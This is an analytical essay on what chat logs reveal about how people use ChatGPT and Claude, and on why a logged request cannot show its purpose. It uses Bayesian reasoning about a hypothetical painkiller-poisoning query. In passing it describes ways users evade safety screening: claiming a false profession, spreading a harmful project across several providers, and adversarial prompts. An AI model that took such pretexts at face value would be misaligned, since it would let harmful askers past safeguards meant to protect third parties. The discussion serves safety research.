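OpenAI's 2025 study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that the share of non-work messages rose from 53% in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of that study, puts the share at roughly 73% for July 2025. A reader comparing this with the latest figure of 67.8% would conclude that people had started using ChatGPT for more of their work again.

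These numbers do not support that conclusion. OpenAI restated the earlier months when it enlarged the sample, and Rijo notes that the new series does not line up exactly with the old one. In the restated series, the non-work share was 48.4% in July 2024, several points below the 2025 study's figure for June 2024. One likely cause is the change in sampling method, which would raise the work share if work conversations tend to run longer.

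Information-seeking shows a similar break. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* reports that its share rose from 14% to 24% in the 2025 study, whereas the restated series shows a smaller rise to a lower end point. Quick look-ups are probably short conversations, which would carry less weight under the new method. Describing a trend therefore requires start and end figures from the same release.

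A category's share of messages can also fall while its volume grows. Between June 2024 and July 2025, the number of non-work messages grew about eightfold and the number of work messages more than threefold, so work messages fell from 47% of the total to roughly a quarter.

### Why the work share fell

The 19-point fall in the work share since July 2024 has at least three possible explanations. People who joined later may use ChatGPT mostly for personal matters, or longtime users may have changed their habits. Work may also have moved to enterprise accounts and Codex, which Signals does not cover.

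The change in who uses ChatGPT makes the first explanation plausible. Suppose that people who joined after July 2024 sent three quarters of the messages in September 2026, and that everyone else still used 51.6% of their messages for work. The overall work share would fall to 32.2% if about 26% of the newcomers' messages were for work. That is close to the actual work share on the Free plan, so new users could account for the whole fall without anyone changing their habits. But the three-quarters figure is an assumption, and the Signals files do not break usage down by the date a user joined.

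There is also good evidence that some work has moved from ChatGPT to Codex. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people outside its original audience of software developers. Within OpenAI, Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for business purposes. The researchers found a similar but weaker shift elsewhere, as one would expect, since OpenAI's staff are not typical office workers.

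However, the loss of technical requests explains only part of the fall in the work share from 51.6% to 32.2%. Even if every technical request had been for work, excluding them from both months would still leave a fall from 44% to 29%. The growth in image requests explains even less. If none of those were for work, the share without them would still have fallen from 52.7% to 35.3%. Workers may also have moved their emails and reports to enterprise accounts, but data on personal accounts cannot show whether they did.

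Whether the decline is bad for OpenAI's business sales depends on its cause. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* interpreted an earlier release as a sign of a possible threat to those sales, because people who used personal accounts at work often persuaded their employers to buy the business version. If the missing work messages now come from those business accounts, the decline means that employers did buy it. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would need to follow the same people over time, including when they switch from a personal account to an employer's.

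### Whether people change their habits

Hicke and Tomlinson followed the same people over time, but only on Bing Copilot and only from April to September 2024. Overall, simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4% of conversations in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten, while more complex information-gathering rose from 12.7% to 19.2% and text generation from 6.1% to 11.6%.

Individual users changed much less than the user population as a whole. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, measured by sentence length, and the share of tasks they completed rose by 2% at most. The corresponding changes in the whole population were about three times as large, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. People who would become heavy users already behaved differently in their early conversations. Researchers who compared heavy with light users at a single moment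 could easily mistake this existing difference for the effect of practice.

OpenAI's long-term records are compatible with Hicke and Tomlinson's finding that users explore at first and then settle on what suits them. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than in their first 28 days and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The doubling shows that people experiment, but they may still have settled into a few uses, because the count of tasks is cumulative and can never fall. Someone who makes one picture in December and then asks only for recipes still counts as having tried both. People can also send more messages while asking for much the same things.

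OpenAI's six-month figure can also include only people who joined between mid-October and the end of November 2025. The sample excludes earlier accounts, and anyone who joined later had not reached six months when the data ended on 31 May 2026.

### What people do with Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on Claude. The latest, from June 2026, covers the chat product and Cowork, in which Claude carries out longer tasks with less supervision. In spring 2026, about 35% of weekday conversations on these products were personal, compared with just under 50% at weekends.

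The report also classifies what Claude produced. Explanations were the most common output, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. More than 80% of the conversations that produced creative writing or recipes were personal, while 82% of those that produced database queries were for work.

Some findings are useful mainly as a check on the method. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A classifier that labelled conversations nearly at random would not have produced these peaks.

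Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026) is the most recent source to give a complete split between work and other uses. It sampled a million conversations from 5–12 February 2026. Personal use of Claude.ai had risen from 35% to 42% since November 2025, and coursework had fallen from 19% to 12%. Work had barely changed, from 46% to 45%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Anthropic attributes part of the change to student holidays and part to an influx of casual users from about February. The days included in a short sample also affect the results. The personal share is nearly 15 points higher on weekends than on weekdays, so one extra weekend day in an eight-day sample would raise it by about two points.

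In the same report, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. Some of this difference arose because the two groups brought different tasks. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, the difference shrank to about 3 points, and it was about 4 after further adjustments for the model, type of use and country.

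This is reasonable evidence that experienced users get better results from the same kind of task, but it is much less certain that experience is the cause. Most people who found Claude useless in their first month had left before anyone measured them, so the long-standing group was left with the satisfied ones. Early adopters may also have been more skilled from the start, as Copilot's heavy users were. Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded, and it may recognise success more easily if longtime users state their requests more clearly. Anthropic mentions both self-selection and the loss of users who quit, but still calls learning an "intriguing potential explanation". The Copilot data give reason to doubt it, since individuals hardly improved over six months.

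### Why ChatGPT and Claude figures cannot be compared directly

It is tempting to put the two companies' numbers side by side and conclude that Claude is the tool for work and ChatGPT the one for everything else. There is probably some truth in this, but the shares measure different things:

| | ChatGPT (Signals) | Claude.ai (*Learning curves*) |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 |
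| What is counted | Messages | Conversations |
| Work | 32.2% | 45% |
| Everything else | 67.8% non-work | 42% personal, 12% coursework |
| Technical use | 4.6% technical help | 35% tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs |
| Coding agent | Codex left out | Claude Code counted with API traffic |

OpenAI's "non-work" category includes coursework, which Anthropic counts separately from "personal" use. Adding Anthropic's personal and coursework shares gives 54% for Claude, still well below ChatGPT's 68%. The comparison is rough, because the ChatGPT figure is seven months newer and, unlike the Claude figure, is based on messages.

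The figures for technical use differ most, by a factor of more than seven, partly because of how the categories are defined. Anthropic gets 35% by matching each conversation to a task from the US list of occupations and adding up the tasks that belong to computing and mathematical jobs. When it classified conversations by output a few months later, code and technical work came to about a sixth. The later sample also included Cowork, and some coding had moved to other products, but the two methods would give different results even on the same day's data. If a user asks why a program crashes and Claude explains the error, the first method counts the conversation as computing work and the second counts it as an explanation.

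Claude and ChatGPT also have different users. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users in spring 2026 and linked their answers to their usage. About 30% worked in computing or mathematical jobs, which employ 4% of US workers, and 12% were women. On ChatGPT, people with typically feminine names sent more than half of the messages. Comparing a survey of fairly regular users with a count of messages by first name may explain part of this gap, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

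Trends within each company's data are safer to compare than levels. Personal use has grown on both services as more casual users have arrived.

### Three outside studies of Claude

Until 2026, outside researchers had to rely on figures published by providers or on public collections such as WildChat. That spring, Anthropic ran a trial in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR each posed their own questions about roughly 250,000 Claude conversations. Anthropic described the results in August in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

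The researchers wrote questions and Anthropic ran them. After a legal and privacy review, the researchers received categories with the percentage of conversations in each, but they never saw the conversations themselves. By contract, Anthropic could review their findings only for users' privacy, information that might help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Within those limits, the researchers were free to publish results that embarrassed the company. Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described how users had got around its safeguards, and it told the researchers which ones. These changes affected less than 5% of conversations in each study.

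These terms are generous by industry standards, but they don't give the researchers full independence. The company's right to object to inaccuracies could in principle be used broadly, and researchers who cannot read the conversations would have little evidence to answer an objection. The researchers also had less chance to refine their questions, because they had a trial run on WildChat instead of the weeks that Anthropic's own staff spend reworking theirs.

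The Stanford group studied how people divide work with Claude and found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning those that affect others or are hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. They did so most often when seeking professional guidance on legal or financial questions. Earlier research had suggested that people keep such tasks for themselves. In nearly three quarters of conversations the user set the direction and Claude assisted, and users usually adapted what it wrote before using it.

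How alarming the first result is depends on how broadly its category is defined. An email to a colleague and a letter that ends a tenancy both affect somebody else, and if the category includes both, "more than half" is less surprising than it sounds. The second result also makes the first less worrying, because a person who directs the work and edits the output has a chance to catch mistakes if they understand the subject. The group found that users vary in how much directing and editing they do.

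Oxford researchers studying mood found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Users also tended to be more intellectually engaged when Claude behaved eccentrically, and satisfied when it was simply helpful. The way absorption, frustration and enjoyment occurred together closely resembled the pattern in a separate study of web browsing.

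These results don't show that Claude's manner caused the user's mood. A cheerful user may draw warmth from the model, and an argumentative one may draw disagreement. Claude also judged both sides of the conversation from the same text. If it rates the model's side of a friendly exchange as "warm" and the user's side as "positive," the two ratings will be correlated even if the user felt nothing in particular.

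To find out how much time programmers save, METR compared how long each task took using various Claude models to Claude's estimate of how long it would have taken without AI. Early results indicate that newer models speed people up considerably more than older ones.

The estimate is the weak point, so METR checked it against an earlier study of developers in which the true completion times were known. Claude's estimates correlated with the true times, which is encouraging, but a correlation shows only that Claude tends to give longer estimates for longer tasks. If Claude doubled every true time, the correlation would still be perfect, but a one-hour task that took 40 minutes with AI would appear to save 80 minutes instead of 20.

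METR's comparison between models is more reliable than any figure for total time saved. If Claude doubles every estimate, the apparent speed-up doubles for both old and new models, and the ratio between them stays correct. This holds only if Claude's estimates are off by the same factor for both. Programmers may give newer models harder or less familiar tasks, and Claude could be worse at estimating those. Oxford and METR were still completing their analyses when Anthropic published these results.

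### After the conversation ends

Logs contain requests and answers but seldom show what came of them, which limits several of these findings. For example, 21.6% of American work requests ask for help with a decision, but the logs usually don't record whether people followed the advice or benefited from it. METR's measure of time saved has the same limit, because a programmer may spend the next morning fixing code that looked finished when the session ended.

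How often people use a model for a task is also a poor guide to how important the task is. A study Anthropic published in November 2026 examined 207,049 sessions of scientific research. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the sessions in Claude and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. But scientists in an accompanying survey ranked generating ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis.

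Linking logs to a survey fills some of the gap. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, 86% said AI had made their work faster and 69% said it had made their work better. These are people's own impressions. Anthropic also left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the weeks it examined, so the survey covers few people who tried Claude once or twice and gave up.

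## Why a logged request does not reveal its purpose

Suppose four people ask a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. One is a nurse checking a prescription, another is writing a crime novel, a third has a teenage son who has just swallowed some tablets, and the fourth wants to poison somebody. Their requests would look nearly identical in the provider's log.

When users don't say what they plan to do with an answer, an analyst has to infer it from what they typed. That inference can succeed only if people with different purposes tend to write different things.

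It is easy to write a request that fits both an innocent and a harmful purpose. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, assembled 45 neutral-sounding queries and paired each with an innocent and a harmful motive. One query asks for classic jokes that have stood the test of time. The innocent asker is a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, and the harmful one wants to rework the jokes to offend particular groups. The researchers kept a query only if at least five of six human readers agreed about the motives, which the readers could judge because they saw them written out. The collection does not show how often such queries occur in real traffic, because the team deliberately sought ambiguous ones and left out, for example, requests involving copyright violations, which are usually obviously harmful.

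Zheng and colleagues then gave 480 participants a query and a motive to imagine, showed them a chatbot's reply, and asked them to rate it. The ratings depended mainly on whether the reply matched what the participant expected. The motive had a negligible effect, and participants preferred a full answer whether their motive was innocent or harmful. If real users react the same way, a thumbs-up or an irritated follow-up message is also weak evidence of purpose. However, the participants only imagined their motives, and someone who really plans to hurt people might react differently.

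Collecting more entries does not help if the wording is the same for every purpose. Let *h* be the share of askers who mean harm. The share of messages that use some particular wording is then:

share with the wording = *h* × (share of harmful askers who use it) + (1 − *h*) × (share of harmless askers who use it)

If 10% of each group use the wording, the total is 10% whether *h* is zero, a fifth or one. A log of a billion messages would therefore give a very precise estimate of that 10% but no information about *h*.

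### Weighing a clue

Usually the groups do differ somewhat, and Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability, gives the size of the effect. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (share of harmful askers who produce it / share of harmless askers who produce it)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% chance that the person asking about painkillers means harm, which is odds of 1 to 4. The person then asks whether the tablets have a taste. If 40% of people who mean harm would ask this and 10% of those who don't would, the likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds become 1 to 1 and the probability rises to 50%. Counting people gives the same answer, because if 20 of 100 askers mean harm and 80 do not, eight from each group would ask about taste.

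Now suppose that the person says instead, "I'm a nurse." If harmful askers say this just as often as harmless ones, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20%, however sincere the message sounds. The table works through several cases with invented figures, each starting from 20%:

| What the person writes | Harmful askers who write it | Harmless askers who write it | Likelihood ratio | New probability of harm |
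|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the tablets have a taste | 40% | 10% | 4 | 50% |
| "I'm a nurse", if both groups say it equally often | 30% | 30% | 1 | 20% |
| "I'm a nurse", if few harmful askers think of saying it | 10% | 40% | 1/4 | 6% |
| "I'm a nurse", if harmless askers seldom bother to explain | 30% | 10% | 3 | 43% |
| States outright a wish to poison someone | 1% | 0.001% | 1,000 | 99.6% |

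The same claim to be a nurse can therefore lower the probability of a harmful purpose, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on how often people with harmful purposes use that excuse. The log does not show how often they do, because nobody has labelled its entries with their true purposes. In *Different Degrees of Explicitness in Intentional Artifacts*, Strohmaier, Prettenhofer and Lux call this the "goal verification problem" in search logs. They argue that any goal a researcher infers from a log remains a hypothesis, because the available logs are mostly anonymous and tracking down users to ask them would be costly or hardly feasible.

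The 20% starting point keeps the arithmetic simple. Harmful purposes are presumably far rarer in ordinary traffic, so the probability of a harmful purpose would still be very low after the question about taste.

### Two meanings of "intent"

Much research on "intent" is about what a person needs to know, which is easier to read from text than why they need to know it. *Inferring Informational Goals from Free-Text Queries* (2013) applies Bayesian reasoning to questions that people ask a software help system in everyday words instead of technical terms. The goal to infer is the information they need, such as how to hide a column in a spreadsheet. To help, the system does not need to infer whether the person is tidying a report or concealing a loss.

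The best-known statistics on ChatGPT measure "intent" in the same narrow sense. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classifies 49% of messages as Asking, 40% as Doing and 11% as Expressing. These labels describe the type of help wanted. The classifier's instructions, reprinted in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), define Asking as seeking information or advice "either at work, at school, or in their personal life", so one label covers a very wide range of reasons. The painkiller question counts as Asking for all four people. If the novelist then requests a draft of the poisoning scene, that message counts as Doing, although the purpose has not changed.

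The labels are still useful for describing behaviour. The study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, compared the first three active months of 449 users with their last three, typically 20 months later. The Expressing share of the average user's messages rose by 13.7 percentage points, and the Asking share fell by 10.6. But the labels do not show whether people had become lonelier, come to trust the chatbot more, or simply got used to chatting with it.

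Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, also use "intent" to mean the output a user wants. They reasoned that a model that understands intent well should give different answers when people want different things, and similar answers when people want the same thing but phrase it differently. They tested five models from the LLaMA and Gemma families in five subject areas. Larger models usually responded more to differences in what people wanted, though the gains were uneven and often modest. Newer models may do better. But even a model with a perfect score would give the same answer to all four people asking about painkillers, because they all want the same information.

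### Outside judges and the searchers themselves

Research on web search provides the clearest test of how well an outsider can infer intent, because some researchers had access to the searchers. This research began with *A taxonomy of web search* (Broder, 2002), which divides queries into three kinds. People use navigational queries to reach a particular site, informational queries to find facts on some page, and transactional queries to do something such as shop or download a file. These categories are closer to the type of help wanted than to the reason for wanting it.

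Broder estimated how common each kind of query was on AltaVista, an early search engine, by surveying users and by reading 400 logged queries. The results were broadly similar: navigational queries made up 24.5% in the survey and 20% in the log, and transactional queries an estimated 36% in the survey and 30% in the log. The totals could be similar even if Broder misclassified individual queries, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Broder did not claim to have classified each query correctly, and called inferring intent from a query "at best an inexact science, but usually a wild guess".

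*Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries* (Lewandowski, Drechsler and von Mach, 2012) collects several later counts, which vary a good deal. Rose and Levinson, whose judges could also see which results people clicked on, classified 11–15% of AltaVista queries as navigational. Lewandowski's own earlier study of three German search engines put the share at 40%. The studies used different engines, years and methods, so the gap could reflect real differences between users as well as errors by the judges.

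Lewandowski and colleagues tested how far judges can agree by paying online workers to classify 49,919 queries from a German search portal, with two workers judging each query. Both workers called 11% of the queries transactional, while at least one did so for 39%, so when one worker saw a transaction in a query, the other usually did not. They agreed more often on navigational queries. Both workers gave that label to 27% of the queries, and at least one gave it to 42%.

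Clicks offered some independent support for the navigational label. The researchers selected queries where at least 90% of all clicks went to the first result, a pattern expected when people already have a site in mind. Both workers had labeled about 81% of these queries navigational, and fewer than 5% had received that label from neither worker. A user's actions after a request can therefore strengthen a guess about its purpose, at least when the guess concerns which page the user wanted.

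Two judges can still agree and both be wrong. Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues, in *Reliability and Validity of Query Intent Assessments* (2013), compared outside judges with the searchers themselves. Eleven academics installed a browser add-on that recorded their Google queries, and from time to time they labelled queries from the previous 48 hours. They labelled 605 in all. Four of the researchers then labelled the same queries without knowing the searchers' answers, with at least two judges for each query. The table gives the average agreement as Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement):

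| What the label describes | Between outside judges | Between judge and searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Whether location matters | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Text, image, video or map wanted | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Whether date or time matters | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Whether the source's authority matters | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Broder's three kinds | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| How specific a result the searcher wanted | 0.26 | 0.05 |

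Judges could identify the topic moderately well, but on Broder's three kinds of query they agreed with the searcher barely more often than they would have by chance. On date and time, the judges agreed with one another moderately well, at 0.48, which many researchers would accept as validation, but their agreement with the people who had typed the queries was only 0.14. A classifier that matches human readers may therefore still be wrong about what the searcher intended.

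This may be because the queries often left out what the searcher wanted. Searchers wanted pictures in 33 cases, including a search for "photosynthesis", and none of those queries contained a word such as "image" or "picture". Of 90 queries that searchers marked as highly sensitive to time, two contained a word about time. Without such words, judges presumably made similar assumptions about what people usually want.

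The low scores do not carry over to chatbots, because eleven academics are a small and unusual group and a search query is much shorter than most conversations. But the difference between the two columns shows that outsiders can understand a user much less well than their agreement with each other suggests, and this applies to readers of chat logs too.

### What lies outside the provider's view

Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic accept the same limit for their own system, Clio, which they write "cannot definitively determine user intentions behind a request". They consider this limitation fundamental, unlike errors such as misread slang or badly grouped conversations, which better models could reduce.

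One reason a logged request does not reveal its purpose is that a person can spread a project over several models. Somebody might ask one company's chatbot about doses, ask another's about taste, and look up the rest in a library. Each company then sees only questions that look like ordinary curiosity, and no log contains the combination that might have alarmed a reader.

Users may also lie about who they are. If a provider answers nurses' questions more fully and this becomes known, other people have a reason to claim to be nurses. The phrase "I'm a nurse" then becomes more common among harmful askers, its likelihood ratio moves towards 1 or beyond, and it stops being useful evidence of a harmless purpose.

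Tamkin and colleagues add that Clio cannot follow what happens after a conversation. Analysts therefore lack the feedback that would show which of their guesses about purpose were right, and they can be wrong for years without noticing.

### When a conversation does reveal a purpose

However, people tell chatbots far more than they told search engines. Strohmaier and colleagues reported that only 1.69% to 3.01% of search queries stated a goal explicitly (for example, "buy a used car in Miami" rather than "car Miami"). Chatbot users often write whole paragraphs. In one conversation from the four-country study, a user lists symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. Someone planning a poisoning could invent the symptoms, but would have little reason to, since any pharmacist would answer the question.

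Most people explain their requests to get a better answer. A false account of their symptoms, job or essay deadline usually gets them worse advice, so an analyst can reasonably take the explanation for an ordinary request at face value. Doubt is most justified when a false explanation would get the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Such requests matter a great deal to a safety team, but they probably make up a small share of conversations and don't justify distrusting ordinary requests.

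Sometimes the harmful aim is part of the request. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a defamatory message about a coworker, and treats this as clear intent to harass whether or not the model complies. Someone reading the log does not have to guess how the user might misuse the answer, because the requested message is itself the means of harm. A trainer who wanted a sample for a harassment workshop could type the same request, but would probably mention the workshop.

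Explicit statements of intent are strong evidence, as the last row of the table of likelihood ratios shows, but their absence provides almost no reassurance. If only 1% of harmful askers state their plans, the other 99% stay silent, as does almost everybody else, so silence lowers the probability of harm only from 20% to 19.8%.

A long history of requests can also seem to reveal a harmful purpose. If an analyst finds three clues, each four times as common among harmful askers as among harmless ones, the first raises the probability of a harmful purpose from 20% to 50%, the second to 80% and the third to 94%. This calculation assumes that the clues are independent within each group, so that a harmless person who produces one is no more likely than other harmless people to produce the next. That assumption is often false. A novelist who asks whether a poison has a taste is quite likely to ask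 next how soon it works and whether a doctor would detect it.

A user's history is also limited as evidence because a novelist may ask the same questions as a poisoner. Suppose that 100 people ask the painkiller question, of whom 70 are nurses or parents, 28 are novelists and two are poisoners. A month of questions about taste, timing and detection virtually rules out the nurses and parents. If novelists and poisoners are equally likely to write such a series, the chance that the person is a poisoner rises from 2% to 7% (two in 30). Another month of similar questions would leave it at 7%. To distinguish them, the analyst needs evidence of something that novelists and poisoners do differently, such as pasting in chapters or asking about a named relative's medication.

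Patterns across accounts can reveal more than any single conversation. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large cluster in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Strangers would rarely do this by coincidence, so the pattern had a high likelihood ratio even though each message had a ratio of about 1. Anthropic investigated the accounts further, concluded that they were engaged in coordinated abuse, and removed them.

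A long history may also hint at a person's age, gender or country, but these details don't show why the person is asking, since any of the four people with the painkiller question could be a 40-year-old woman in Canada.

### Tests of how well models infer intent

Language models now do most of this reading. Several recent studies have measured how well they do it, and the results depend heavily on what each study counts as the right answer.

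The reference answers for intent in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) are annotators' inferences. Annotators saw each prompt with no further context, wrote one sentence on the user's underlying intent, and marked the prompt as safe or harmful. The final set contains 1,275 prompts, chosen because they were difficult. The annotators agreed moderately on whether prompts were safe or harmful, with a kappa of 0.55. Their marks matched the labels in WildGuardMix, an existing safety dataset, for 72% of prompts. The mismatches were concentrated among adversarial prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safeguards and which people with something to hide are most likely to write.

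The same study also had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model released in 2024, write intents. Their average similarity to the human versions was 0.50, on a scale where 1 means practically the same meaning, and the study treats this as a poor result. A current model would probably score higher, but the score only measures similarity to the annotators' guesses. The final set has only 1,724 annotations, so most prompts have just one reader's guess.

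*Asking Grok* (2026) examines why people on social media call on the chatbot Grok during public conversations. The researchers had Gemma 3, an open model from Google, label the intent and topic of each request based on the request, Grok's reply and, where available, one other post for context. They then compared its labels with those of two research assistants. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate across categories so that common ones do not dominate, was 0.767 for intent and 0.762 for topic.

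By this measure, Gemma was as good at labelling intent as topic. But in the search study by Verberne and colleagues, agreement on topic fell only from 0.56 to 0.42 when the searcher supplied the correct label, while agreement on Broder's categories fell from 0.29 to 0.09. Agreement on the Grok intent labels could drop similarly if users supplied the correct ones, and comparing them with research assistants' labels would not reveal it.

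Other studies avoid the verification problem by inventing the purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) uses sets of three prompts on the same topic: one benign, one malicious and one dual-use, which could plausibly serve either purpose. Four computer science students checked that the prompts fitted these descriptions. A model that recognises the benign and malicious versions can identify a purpose the writer put into the words, but the dual-use version has no correct purpose to identify.

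*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a way of training models to judge the safety of an answer instead of simply refusing. Its grader allows for requests that don't reveal their purpose by rating a user's intent as definitely benign, definitely malicious or unclear. One of the paper's examples of unclear intent is a request for code to get back into one's own account, since someone could use the same code to break into another person's. OpenAI's work classifier has no unclear category, so it must assign a label even when the purpose is uncertain.

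*Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests what happens when users explain themselves over several turns. A language model plays the user, given a harmless scenario and an instruction to write an explanation that sounds "natural and credible". The test can show whether a chatbot becomes more helpful once it hears a good reason, but not whether it can distinguish true reasons from false ones, because every reason comes from a harmless scenario. The method also shows how little effort a credible explanation now takes, since anyone with a harmful purpose could give a language model a false scenario and the same instruction.

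When researchers set the goal themselves, they can check a model's inference exactly. In one experiment in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), models had to identify a simulated person's true goals in planning problems that involved a human and a robot. Each model first wrote questions about those goals. DeepSeek, another language model, received the questions and the true goals, and its output went back to the first model, which then tried again to identify the goals. Mistral asked six questions on average, Qwen four and Gemma two, and most of the questions were about the robot's goals rather than the person's. The experiment tests whether a model can ask useful questions, but not whether it can handle false answers from a person.

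None of these tests compares a model's reading of a real conversation with the user's own account of why they wrote it. The scores show that models can often recognise a purpose that the text states or strongly implies, and that they agree fairly well with human readers when the purpose is less clear. It is still unknown how often models and human readers are both wrong about the user's purpose.

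### How far the limit holds

Dumais and colleagues wrote in 2013 that logs "cannot tell us people's intent". This is true of chatbots, as it was of search engines, in the sense that a log never contains the purpose itself. But a chatbot log can still provide evidence of purpose, since a few sentences of explanation from the user can make an otherwise unclear purpose nearly certain.

Nobody can observe another person's purpose, and courts convict people on inferred intent, which is a good reason not to demand certainty from a log. But a court can also consider what the accused bought, whom they quarrelled with and what they did next, and it can have witnesses questioned. A provider usually has only what the person typed, and the person may have typed it with the provider's rules in mind.

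A provider can make some decisions without knowing a request's purpose. Zheng and colleagues conclude that designers should put more effort into how a chatbot declines than into detecting intent. Their participants minded a refusal least when it gave general information but left out the details somebody could act on. A provider can give the same reply to the nurse, the novelist and the poisoner, although the nurse may need the exact figure it leaves out.

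A published claim about purpose needs more support than a claim about requests. "Two per cent of users asked about dangerous doses" and "two per cent of users said they were nurses" are both counts, which an analyst can correct for classifier errors. An analyst who writes that "two per cent of users were nurses" must also assume that people told the truth, and one who writes that "a fifth of those who asked about doses meant harm" needs figures that the log does not contain.

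Those figures are the shares in the formula at the start of this section. With them, an analyst could solve for *h* as when correcting for classifier errors, and the result would be just as sensitive to small mistakes. Suppose that 16% of people who ask about painkiller doses also ask about taste. If 40% of harmful askers and 10% of harmless ones do this, then 20% of all askers mean harm. If the harmless figure is really 13%, only 11% of askers mean harm. An analyst can estimate a classifier's error rates by labelling conversations by hand, but reading more of the log does not help here because the two shares have to come from people whose purposes the analyst knows from another source.

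## Asking users for their reasons

A provider can ask people why they type what they type, through short questions during use, surveys, interviews or diaries. Researchers outside the company can ask people to donate their chat histories and then question the donors. All these methods depend on people's memory, candour and willingness to take part.

### Questions at the moment of use

In experience sampling, researchers ask people brief questions as they go about their day, before they have had time to forget. Participants in Google's yearly study answer questions for five days and send photos of things that are hard to describe. Google spreads the study over several months to see whether people's reasons change. Asking a few such questions in 2013 might have shown that many people searching for flu were following the news.

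A chatbot can ask users for their reasons inside the product. In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026), students had to choose one of seven intentions before each conversation, such as generating code, debugging it or asking about a lecture. They could not change the choice later, so they had to start a new conversation if their aim changed. Every conversation therefore has a label chosen by the user, but most of the labels describe the type of help users want rather than why they want it. A student who picks "generate code" may want an example to learn from or homework to hand in. The researchers also worried that too many interruptions would make students stop using the chatbot, and customers of a commercial product can leave more easily than students can.

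Asking users for their reasons after a conversation interrupts them less. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) used a language model to interview people right after they had chatted with another model. The researchers collected 1,989 sessions through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 1,206 after filtering.

### Diaries and interviews

A diary needs only one entry a day, so it interrupts people less but relies more on their memory. In *From Perception to Action* (2026), a study of chatbots' energy use, 11 people answered four questions a day for five days while software recorded the length and energy use of every exchange. Researchers can compare the two records to check whether people who felt they had cut back really did. But all 11 participants came from the researchers' personal and professional networks, and acquaintances may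 be unusually keen to report what the researchers hope to hear.

Interviews allow more detail. For *Relying on LLMs* (2026), a researcher met 16 students for about an hour and a half each. The students described what they used chatbots for, then opened recent chats showing those uses. It is harder to give a vague or idealised account with the chat on the screen, although the students chose which chats to show. The sessions alone took about 24 hours.

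Anthropic has reduced this cost by having Claude conduct the interviews. Its tool, Anthropic Interviewer, drafts questions for researchers to edit, interviews each person for 10 to 15 minutes, and helps analyse the transcripts. In the first test, Anthropic (2025) interviewed 1,250 professionals from crowdworking sites: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs.

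In December 2025, Anthropic invited users of Claude.ai to answer questions from Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did so within a week. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports that many people began by talking about productivity. When Claude asked what greater productivity would make possible, they talked about life outside work, and one office worker in Colombia recalled cooking with their mother instead of finishing tasks. Anthropic concluded that 19% mainly wanted to do better work and 11% mainly wanted time for family and leisure. Without the follow-up question, a survey would probably have counted many of the second group in the first.

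A follow-up question can also lead people to make up a reason, because asking what lies behind a wish implies that something does. Someone who just wants to get through their email may give a nobler reason. Anthropic points to other biases, including that the participants were active users who already found Claude worth using, and that the interview asked about hopes before fears.

### Joining answers to logs

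People's descriptions of their use do not always match the logs. In the study of professionals, 65% said that AI mainly worked with them on tasks, and 35% said that it mainly did tasks for them. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations, the figures were 47% for working with users and 49% for doing tasks for them. Anthropic suggests that the two groups may differ, that users may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, or that people may see their use as more collaborative than it is.

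Some of the gap could also come from a few people who hand over many whole tasks, because the interviews counted people and the logs counted conversations.

Linking each person's answers to their own log removes the differences between samples. For interviews held in December 2025, Anthropic committed to analysing answers alongside identifiable account information only in anonymised form, for example by aggregating them. For sessions since 23 March 2026, Anthropic may combine answers with aggregated summaries of people's Claude usage, and may compare one person's answers across several studies. In April, Anthropic (2026) began using the interview tool for a monthly survey on AI and the economy. However, people who know their answers are tied to an account may be more guarded.

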